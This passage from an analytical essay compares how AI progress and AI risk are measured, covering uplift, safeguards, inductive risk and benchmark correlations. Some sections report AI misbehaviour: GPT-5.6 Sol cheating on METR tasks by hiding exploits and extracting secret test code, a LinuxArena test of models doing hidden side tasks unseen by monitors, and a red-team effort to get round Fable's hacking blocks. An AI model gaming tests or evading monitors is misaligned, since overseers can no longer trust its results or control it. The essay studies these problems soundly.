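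Hendrycks and colleagues write that such systems can arrive before or after AGI. This seems most plausible for Pandemic AI and Cyberwarfare AI, which could be very good at one thing and very bad at most others. It is harder to imagine a superintelligence that is not also an AGI.

The list is fairly good evidence for the premise, since a large group that wanted a single number for progress did not use that number to define the dangers. However, most of the six items still describe what a system can do. A capability standard could add tests for them without changing the rest of its language, so the difference between breadth and peaks is a weak reason to have two standards.

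### Better than whom?

Progress scales usually compare AI with people. Morris and colleagues rate systems against percentiles of skilled adults, and the AGI Score compares them with a well-educated adult. An assessor worried about misuse asks about uplift, or how much a system adds to what a person could do with the tools already available.

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful project when they have the AI system as well as ordinary tools. If the system raises a student's chance from 1% to 6% and a veteran specialist's from 50% to 51%, the uplift is 5 percentage points for the student and 1 for the specialist. Nobody could work out either figure from the system's own percentile.

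Anthropic made both kinds of comparison when it tested Mythos 5.1. On a set of virology questions that included images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. On a progress scale, that would be an outstanding result.

Anthropic also asked specialists to develop scenarios for catastrophic attacks with the model's help, and to rate that help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields, and a 4 meant rare insights that a world-leading expert might provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

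These ratings are rough because there were so few raters, and trials that compare people with and without a system provide firmer evidence. But the reviewers' comments suggest why a model can excel in an exam and still be only a moderately useful assistant. The model made errors of scale, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. People who knew enough to challenge it tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. The uplift therefore depends on who uses the model, which an exam result doesn't reflect.

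Risk assessments also compare models with people. The upper end of Anthropic's 0-to-4 scale refers to human experts, and so do its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One threshold, CB-1, is the ability to help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. Anthropic is not certain that Mythos 5.1 has this ability but treats it as if it does, a precaution that a progress score doesn't need. CB-2 is the ability to replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon, and Anthropic judges that the model lacks this ability.

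Progress scales can also become more like uplift measures. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison group may use tools. In their example, a tester might best compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the practical alternative. A scale that used this comparison would account for existing tools, as uplift does, but would still rate the system on its own.

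Uplift, unlike a percentile, depends on what else is on the market. Suppose a rival company gives away a model that raises the student's chance to 5%. The uplift from the original system falls from 5 points to 1, although the system hasn't changed and the student is no less dangerous than before. A company that compares each new model only with the previous one could release ten models that each add one point, and never report more than a small uplift, even though together they add 10 points. An assessor can avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline, such as a library and a search engine, but then the figure no longer measures the difference the latest release makes.

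Testers can't calculate uplift from percentile scores alone, because they need to find out what people can do without the system. This difference therefore calls for another measure, but the tasks can stay the same. Testers could give them to the system alone, to people with ordinary tools, and to similar people who also have the system. Comparing the system with the group without it would give a progress rating, and comparing the two groups of people would give the uplift.

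### One model, two products

Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 went on general release, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) adds that access was at first limited to certain organisations in the United States.

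They differ in the safeguards around the weights. When someone uses Fable, a detector monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second AI model, which decides whether to block it. If it does, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place on most interfaces. The blocks were triggered consistently in Anthropic's hacking tests, so Fable performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8.

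| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | identical to Mythos | identical to Fable |
| Blocks on risky biology and hacking requests | on | relaxed for approved users |
| Who can use it | the general public | vetted people and organisations |
| Hacking ability in use | about that of Opus 4.8 | the strongest of any model Anthropic has released |

Levels of AGI would put both products in the same cell, because it rates what a system could do. Anthropic's summary of benchmark results lists them in a single column, with separate scores only for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical jobs at a computer's command line. Mythos completed 60.9% of them and Fable 55.8%. Some of the jobs involve computational biology, so Fable's blocks may have lowered its score. Someone measuring AI progress would presumably use the higher figure, while a customer choosing a product would want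 the lower one.

The blocks clearly affect risk, but it is less clear which product is riskier. A criminal who stole a Mythos customer's login would have a much better hacking assistant than he could buy. Anyone can use Fable, so a reliable way around its blocks could spread to many people. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to look for one, and the firm's testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions they got one by combining its output with that of a less capable model.

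Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable's help, and it concludes that Fable gives hackers no uplift over Opus 4.8. Both claims use other AI models as the baseline, whereas the baseline for Anthropic's biologists was textbooks and web searches. Comparing against other models may be reasonable for a product that replaces an older one, but it doesn't show how much Opus 4.8 itself adds to a hacker's ordinary tools.

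For harms that the blocks don't address, the number of users may matter more than anything else. Suppose one conversation in a million leaves a distressed user worse off. This would happen 100 times a month in a product with 100 million monthly conversations, but about once every ten months in one with 100,000. The larger product would produce a thousand times as many cases with the same weights and failure rate. A progress measure doesn't need to record reach, but under EU law reach counts in deciding which models need closer supervision.

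The instructions given to a model also affect how often it helps with harmful requests. Anthropic sent it such requests in seven languages and counted how often the response did not help with the harm. The rate was 94.67% without additional instructions and 99.53% on Anthropic's own website, where the company adds instructions before the user's message. The failure rate fell by a factor of about eleven, from 5.33% to 0.47%. The requests were deliberately difficult and the grading was strict, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

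Risk depends on what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals, from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The incidents changed Anthropic's view of how its models behave but not of what they can do, so a progress score would have stayed the same.

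Risk sometimes depends on how well people can monitor the system. LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 15% of the time against the monitor then in use. Mythos 5.1 was better at concealment but faced a stronger monitor, and it succeeded 22% of the time without extended thinking and 13.9% of the time with it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not much better at undermining its current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at undermining the oversight in place at the time.

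The case for a separate language for risk is strong here, because no summary of capability results shows who has access to a model or how good the monitor is. Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale covers some of this, and a broader standard could add categories for safeguards, access and reach. Those categories would need revising much more often than the capability rating. For example, Anthropic plans to relax Mythos's hacking blocks for more customers, which will change the risk without changing the model's weights.

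### Open and sealed tests

Outsiders can repeat an open test, but developers can also train their models for it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on data identical or very similar to the test. They suggest that evaluators rephrase the questions or use similar ones that the model has not seen. They also define the AGI Score by descriptions of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. This lets graders use the best tests available at the time, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

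Contamination can happen without any intention to cheat. Mythos 5.1 scored 91% in mathematics on problems from research papers that appeared online in June 2026, and its training data runs up to the same month. Anthropic has not checked for overlap and says it cannot rule it out. For another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and had a second model search the transcripts for answers that Mythos 5.1 had looked up.

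Even a gain made without cheating can be hard to interpret once a test is popular. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 on a version of a well-known contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier Claude models. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on similar tasks, in which case the result may overstate how much better the model is at AI research in general.

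Tests of dangerous abilities also give developers a reason to keep scores down, because a low score can help them get permission to release a model. Developers who want to advertise progress have a reason to push scores up. Refusals make it easy to get a low danger score, because a model that declines to answer a question about viruses gets no marks, however much it knows. Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores in several of its weapons tests, and it reported results from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. A less careful company could have counted the refusals and published a reassuringly low score.

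Morris and colleagues worry that a developer could train a model on a published test of weapons skills, which is a reason to keep such tests secret. Other risk evidence is sensitive for different reasons. For instance, Anthropic tracks how much AI is speeding up the company's research but leaves many of its leading indicators out of its public risk report.

Risk tests do not always need to be secret. ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 real software vulnerabilities, tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Researchers at Berkeley developed it with collaborators from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several universities. Publishing such a test is easier to defend in computer security than in biology, because programmers can fix the flaws before the test is published, as Mozilla did with the Firefox flaws in Anthropic's test. A developer could still use the benchmark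 to train a model to hack better. Some progress tests are also partly secret. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well AI learns to play unfamiliar games, some of which are private.

A standard can define an ability, set a cut-off and publish each model's result while a few testers keep the questions secret, so the conflict over publication doesn't call for another language or even another summary. Secrecy does remove some of the benefit of sharing a standard, because outsiders can't repeat the test. If only the developers have the questions, everyone else has to trust the results they report.

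## How the cost of error sets the evidence required

Anthropic's precaution over Mythos 5.1 and known weapons is reasonable because wrongly calling a model harmless could lead to deaths. A wrong entry in a table of progress does much less harm, so a researcher who tracks progress could look at the same results and wait for better evidence.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk". Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the best-known argument about it is older. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) assumes that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thinks this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal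 amount of a toxic ingredient, but we could be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concludes that scientists make value judgments while doing science, as well as when choosing what to study.

Richard Jeffrey disputed Rudner's assumption that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) considers a batch of polio vaccine that is probably, but not certainly, free of active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to inoculate children. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe, the doctor gets the wrong advice. Applying the doctor's stricter requirement to everyone would mean rejecting a vaccine that the vet could reasonably use. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should tell them both the probability and leave the decisions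 to them.

Rudner had already answered this. He argued that reporting a probability of 90% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view differs greatly from ordinary scientific practice. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

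Heather Douglas gives a better answer to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), where she argues that scientists risk error long before they have a conclusion to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave dioxins to rats and examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists re-examined the same liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the tumour count changed each time. In 1990, the seven pathologists disagreed about some slides and decided those by majority vote.

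In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, a pathologist has to decide whether to count borderline slides as tumours. Counting them all as harmless may leave the public exposed to a poison, but industry may face needless rules if they are all counted as tumours. Any estimate of the probability that dioxins cause cancer depends partly on these counts, and the official who reads the estimate may never hear about the borderline slides.

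Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore less complete than it looks, although it may still be worth aiming for. A pathologist can report how many slides were borderline and give the totals both ways, but she can't do this for every choice, and she won't notice some of them. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also defends Rudner's conclusion and argues that scientists who advise policymakers have to make value judgments for practical reasons, even if they report their results in some other form.

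### Accepting a definition

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend the idea to definitions of AGI. A definition can favour some goals, tasks or beings over others, and this can have large effects on society. For example, a definition that counted only paid work might draw research money away from tools for people who look after relatives at home. The critics therefore argue that social and political values should influence which definition people accept, just as those values influence how much evidence a drug needs. They use the word "accept" because it is unclear whether a definition is a scientific claim.

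It is right to be careful about applying inductive risk to definitions. A definition can't be false in the way that a claim about whether a batch of vaccine contains active virus can, so it is hard to say what the error would be. Douglas distinguishes the consequences of an error from the direct consequences of a choice, such as harm to people whom researchers experiment on without their consent. A definition's effect on research funding looks like a direct consequence. This effect is a good reason to consider values when choosing a definition, but that reason doesn't depend on inductive risk.

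Inductive risk applies much more directly when testers judge whether a particular system meets a definition or danger threshold that has already been chosen. Their judgment is a factual claim, and they can wrongly conclude that the system meets the definition or threshold, or that it doesn't.

### From costs to a cut-off

Suppose that restricting a system costs *C* and averts a loss *L* if the system proves dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous. Without the restriction, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the cost is *C* whether or not the danger is real. Restricting the system is therefore better when *pL* > *C*, which is the same as:

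*p* > *C*/*L*

This follows from the rule Jeffrey uses for rational choice, which is to pick the action with the greatest expected value. Here is how it works for a system that has a 20% probability of being dangerous:

| | *L* = 2 | *L* = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of restriction (*C*) | 1 | 1 |
| Cut-off (*C*/*L*) | 50% | 5% |
| Expected loss without restriction (*pL*) | 0.4 | 4 |
| Better choice | leave the system alone | restrict it |

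When *L* is 2, the two errors are equally bad. Restricting a harmless system loses 1, and failing to restrict a dangerous one loses 2 but saves the 1 that restriction would have lost. The 50% cut-off therefore suits a progress report whose author considers it equally bad to credit a model with an ability it lacks and to miss one it has. If the model had a 20% chance of having the ability, she would write "not shown", while a risk assessor who puts *L* at 20 would write "treat as dangerous".

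They would agree if the probability were 2% or 80%. The cost of error makes a difference only when the probability falls between their cut-offs. In practice the gap may be wider than 5% to 50%, because a cautious scientist may want a probability well above 50% before announcing a discovery.

Both verdicts are based on the same 20% probability. A shared standard could serve both readers by publishing that probability, as Jeffrey would have wanted, but if it published only "dangerous" or "not dangerous", it would have to favour one of them. Inductive risk is therefore a good argument against a shared verdict but a weaker one against shared measures.

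The rule assumes that somebody can estimate *p* and put *C* and *L* on one scale, even if *C* is lost sales and *L* is lost lives. The size of *L* also depends on how one weighs different kinds of harm. The rule further assumes that the restriction prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the cut-off doubles, from 5% to 10% in the example. Finally, the rule considers only two options, whereas a real company could restrict part of a system or run another test first.

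Who bears the losses also matters. A company takes much of the loss from holding back a product, while the harm from an attack falls mostly on other people. If the company counts only its own losses, it will set a higher cut-off than the public would want.

When nobody can justify a probability, one alternative is to follow the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, restricting the system can lose at most 1, while leaving it alone can lose 2 in one case and 20 in the other. Restriction is therefore the minimax choice in both cases, however unlikely the danger. Jeffrey thought this far too pessimistic as a general policy, because it treats nature as an opponent trying to hurt us. But he allowed that maximum caution is sometimes wise, and said that we lacked an account of when.

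### Precaution in practice

OpenAI has several times treated a model as dangerous without proof that it was. It rates dangerous abilities at levels such as "High" and "Critical", which trigger safeguards. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry. In biology, that means it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. The company wrote that it had no definitive evidence of this and was taking a precautionary approach. A staff member said releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune (2025). The safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking the same classification for the same reason.

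In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, was very capable but below the High threshold. In February 2026, it treated the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High. It again had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but wrote that it could not rule this out.

These decisions fit the *C*/*L* rule quite well. If the loss from a missed danger would far exceed the cost of the safeguards, a company should act on a fairly low probability. But "cannot rule out" is a vague cut-off. Taken literally, it would cover almost any model, since hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero. OpenAI evidently doesn't take it literally, or it would have had trouble placing GPT-5.2-Codex below High. It must start taking precautions at some probability, but we can't tell from the phrase whether that is 5% or 40%.

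Precautionary labels can also mislead people following progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) quoted the company's caveat about evidence, but then treated the precaution as a claim about ability, taking Altman's post to mean that OpenAI believed the model was good enough to meaningfully enable real harm.

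A model's label can change even if its ability doesn't. Suppose cheaper safeguards reduce *C* from 1 to 0.5 while *L* stays at 20. The cut-off falls from 5% to 2.5%, and a model with a 4% probability of being dangerous moves from "leave alone" to "restrict". On a chart of progress, the change would look like a new ability. A developer could avoid this confusion by publishing its estimate of the model's ability separately from its decision about safeguards.

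### Three time horizons for one model

Sometimes the disagreement starts before anyone can estimate a probability. METR (2026) encountered this in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours. It may finish those tasks in minutes. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs.

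METR tests models on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on them more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of software set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

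The result depends enormously on how METR counts these runs:

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| as failure (the usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| not at all (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

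Someone measuring progress would probably prefer the 11.3-hour figure. It follows METR's usual method, so it can be compared with other models' results. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, it puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Of the three figures, it also comes closest to showing how much work the model will do in the way a customer asked. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

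Discarding the cheating runs leaves METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. It could also overstate the model's ability. If GPT-5.6 Sol tended to cheat when it could not find an honest solution, discarding those runs would remove some of its failures.

The figure a risk assessor should use depends on the danger. If she is worried that AI could take over the work of AI research, 270 hours is probably too high, because stolen answers don't advance research. If she also fears a missed danger more than a false alarm, she could reasonably use 40 hours, the upper end of the first interval, instead of the 11.3 hours that would appear in a progress report.

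If she is worried that a model will get around the controls people place on it, the cheating is itself evidence. She may learn more about that danger from seeing the model extract hidden source code than from seeing it finish an ordinary programming job. She would also want to know how often the model cheated and how, but none of the three horizons includes that information.

METR's problem is like the pathologists' problem with borderline slides, because someone has to classify the runs before calculating a horizon. Its solution is close to Jeffrey's, because it published all three results, which let readers see how much the classification mattered. Readers still depend on METR's definition of cheating and its ability to detect it. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

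Despite all this, METR reached a conclusion about risk. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this judgement partly on measurements of progress, namely other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the company's review.

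Sometimes one estimate is enough to assess both progress and risk. In an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It used this estimate to describe the model as on trend and to help argue that the model was a low-risk improvement. Presumably even 350 minutes was too short to worry METR, so its conclusion didn't depend on exactly how harmful a mistake would be.

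METR thought it a good sign that OpenAI had detected and reported overt misbehaviour in its own use of the model, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the cheating rate would make time horizons easier to measure, but it would not necessarily reassure a risk assessor.

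### How hard to try

"Elicitation" is testers' term for getting a model to show what it can do. They try different prompts, give the model tools, allow it many attempts or switch off its refusals. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software, and a "railfree" version of the model that apparently lacked some of the usual safeguards.

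Risk assessors usually look for the most a system can do, because a determined attacker will look for it too. Suppose a model produces a working exploit in 5% of attempts. A single attempt will probably fail, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one working exploit (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>), which he can use if he can tell it from the failures. Reporting only the 5% success rate, though accurate, would understate what he can achieve.

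Progress reports may need to measure typical rather than maximum performance, especially if the question is how useful AI has become. An office worker who asks for a summary doesn't run the request 50 times and pick the best result. But a researcher who wants to know how far AI has advanced in principle has as much reason as a risk assessor to look for the maximum. Morris and colleagues also rate potential in their grid. A standard can ask testers to report both typical and maximum performance, so this difference doesn't require a separate vocabulary.

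Comparing models over time requires testers to put similar effort into each one. If they spend a day on an old model and a month on its successor, some of the apparent progress will come from their extra effort. A risk assessor has less reason to keep the effort equal, since she needs to know whether the new model is dangerous, regardless of how the old one would have performed with more help from testers.

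She also has to decide when to stop testing. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt. More testing reduces the chance of missing an ability the model has, but doesn't remove it. A day of trying may be enough if missing the ability would do little harm, but weeks of failed attempts may not be enough if the ability could help someone start a pandemic.

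## How well general capability predicts danger

Testing a model properly for one dangerous ability can take weeks, and an assessor may have many abilities to test. If a general capability score predicted the results well enough, the assessor could skip much of that work, and a standard for measuring progress might also work for risk. This is the best empirical reply to the critics of Levels of AGI.

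The reply depends on three assumptions. The first is that a general score predicts dangerous abilities, such as knowing how to make a pathogen. The second is that dangerous abilities predict harmful acts. The third is that the score directly predicts ongoing harms that need no unusual ability, such as discrimination by a system that screens loan applications.

### One factor behind many tests

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks, which ranged from academic knowledge to paid professional work. One model at two effort settings counts as two configurations. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

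Principal component analysis is a common way to turn this pattern into a single score:

1. Put the results in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale the columns so that they all have the same average and spread. Otherwise a benchmark with a maximum of 1,000 points would swamp one with a maximum of 10.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. This is the first principal component.
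4. Use each model's value on that weighted sum as its general score.

If *b* benchmarks all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component accounts for this share of the variation in scores:

(1 + (*b* − 1) × *r*) / *b*

For twelve benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the formula gives 81%, close to the 79.4% that Zhu found. So saying that one factor explains most differences between models is largely another way of saying that the benchmarks correlate, without explaining why they do.

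One reason is that newer models tend to be better at most things, just as newer phones have better cameras and faster chips. Among phones released this month, though, the camera would be a poor guide to the chip. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor. When Zhu removed the date trend, the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

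That is still a large share, but three factors predicted scores on the benchmarks of professional work slightly better than one did, at least with the best-fitting prediction methods. Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu notes that Burnell and others found three factors across 29 models in 2023, while Maimon and others found eight across 60 models in 2026. Zhu adds that the number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors to keep.

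The research group Epoch AI uses another method for its Capabilities Index, because most models have results on only some benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predict the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* with this formula:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub> × (*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues found the values that best fitted 1,324 known scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. GPT-4's capability came out at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, though Epoch rescales these numbers for its public index. On an imaginary benchmark with *D* = 2 and α = 2, the formula gives a predicted score of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

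The estimates predict at least one other measure of progress well, accounting for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything a model can do. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

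Specialised models are a bigger problem for a risk assessor. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI research, quotes Epoch's warning that such models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their field.

### From general scores to dangerous knowledge

Neither Zhu's factor nor Epoch's index includes a direct comparison with danger. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made one in *Safetywashing*, though they were worried about a different problem. They feared that developers might present a more capable model as a safer one, which they call "safetywashing".

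The researchers calculated a general score for each of 26 chat models, using the first principal component of their results on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. This component accounted for 71% of the variation in those results. The figure was 78% for 27 base models, which had not yet had the extra training that produces a chatbot. The researchers then measured how closely the ranking on each safety benchmark matched the ranking by general score, after arranging every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

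| What counts as safer | Benchmark | Correlation with general capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| avoiding stereotypes common in the United States | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
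| resisting prompts that people wrote to get around refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
| behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| knowing less about chemical weapons | WMDP, chemistry | −0.81 |
| knowing less about cyberattacks | WMDP, cybersecurity | −0.86 |
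| knowing less about biological weapons | WMDP, biology | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. The top rows were a problem for their purposes because a developer could improve those scores just by training a bigger model. The bottom rows are the most useful for someone who wants one standard. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, and more capable models did much better on it, so a progress score would have been a good guide to which models had the most of this knowledge.

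Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, was an even better guide in biology, with a correlation of −0.91 across the models for which Ren and colleagues could estimate it. A regulator who wanted only a rough warning about weapons knowledge might have been able to use compute instead of a capability scale.

The models in this study are now old, and their general scores spanned a wide range, from at least −7.56 for a tiny version of Qwen to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. A high correlation over such a range mostly confirms that large models know more about weapons than tiny ones, but regulators more often have to compare the most capable models with each other.

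Suppose the correlation is 0.87 across all models, and the regulator looks only at a group whose general scores are a quarter as spread out. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation within that group is:

(0.87 × 0.25) / √(1 − 0.87² + 0.87² × 0.25²) ≈ 0.40

Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 0.40 as low. So a general capability score can predict danger very well across the whole history of AI but only moderately well among this year's leading models.

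We also can't use a correlation across existing models to predict what will happen when a developer deliberately changes one of them. If a company trains a model to forget what it knows about viruses, its general score may barely move, even if it becomes less dangerous. And even if general scores ranked every model correctly by danger, somebody would still have to test a few of them directly to find the score at which the danger begins.

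A larger and more recent study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, supports many of the 2024 findings. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Model rankings on reasoning tests matched those on knowledge tests about as well as rankings on different reasoning tests matched each other. Safety benchmarks in the paper's "unsafe behavior" group correlated strongly and negatively with capability, as WMDP had. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024, so they don't seem specific to one generation.

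The evidence that general scores predict dangerous knowledge is fairly strong for written tests across models that vary widely in ability. It is weaker for models of similar ability, and written tests don't measure whether a model can use its knowledge.

### Hacking skill

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on practical hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. It uses the results to estimate each model's time horizon, here the length of task the model can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The horizon would become 2.8 times as long in a year at the slower rate and 5.9 times as long at the faster one. Two newer models,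 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

Some of the evidence supports using a general score. From METR's results, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, close to the 4.7 months for hacking tasks. Tracking software skills alone would have given a roughly correct idea of how fast hacking skills were improving.

But hacking skill may have jumped further than software skill with Mythos Preview. Including the model shortens the doubling time for software only from 4.2 months to 4, whereas its hacking results were far above the trend. This is only weak evidence. The hacking tests have just six tasks of eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can't tell how far its ability extends. AISI also doesn't know whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend.

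In July 2026 AISI compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with those of closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap depended on the kind of test:

| Open-weight model | Short hacking tasks | Simulated 32-step attack on a company |
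| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI rules out using these results to estimate how far open models lag in biology or persuasion, which would be possible if one general score were enough. Even within hacking, DeepSeek V4-Pro looks much stronger on short tasks than in a long simulated attack. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. If planning was the problem, general ability matters for serious attacks. Morris and colleagues suggested this when they described general ability as a floor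 beneath a model's strongest skills.

The gap also varies between models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers later found another open model, Kimi K3, to be better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but still far behind the leading American models. General progress seems to be a useful early warning of hacking ability, but the evidence for relying on it in place of direct tests is only moderate.

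### From ability to harmful act

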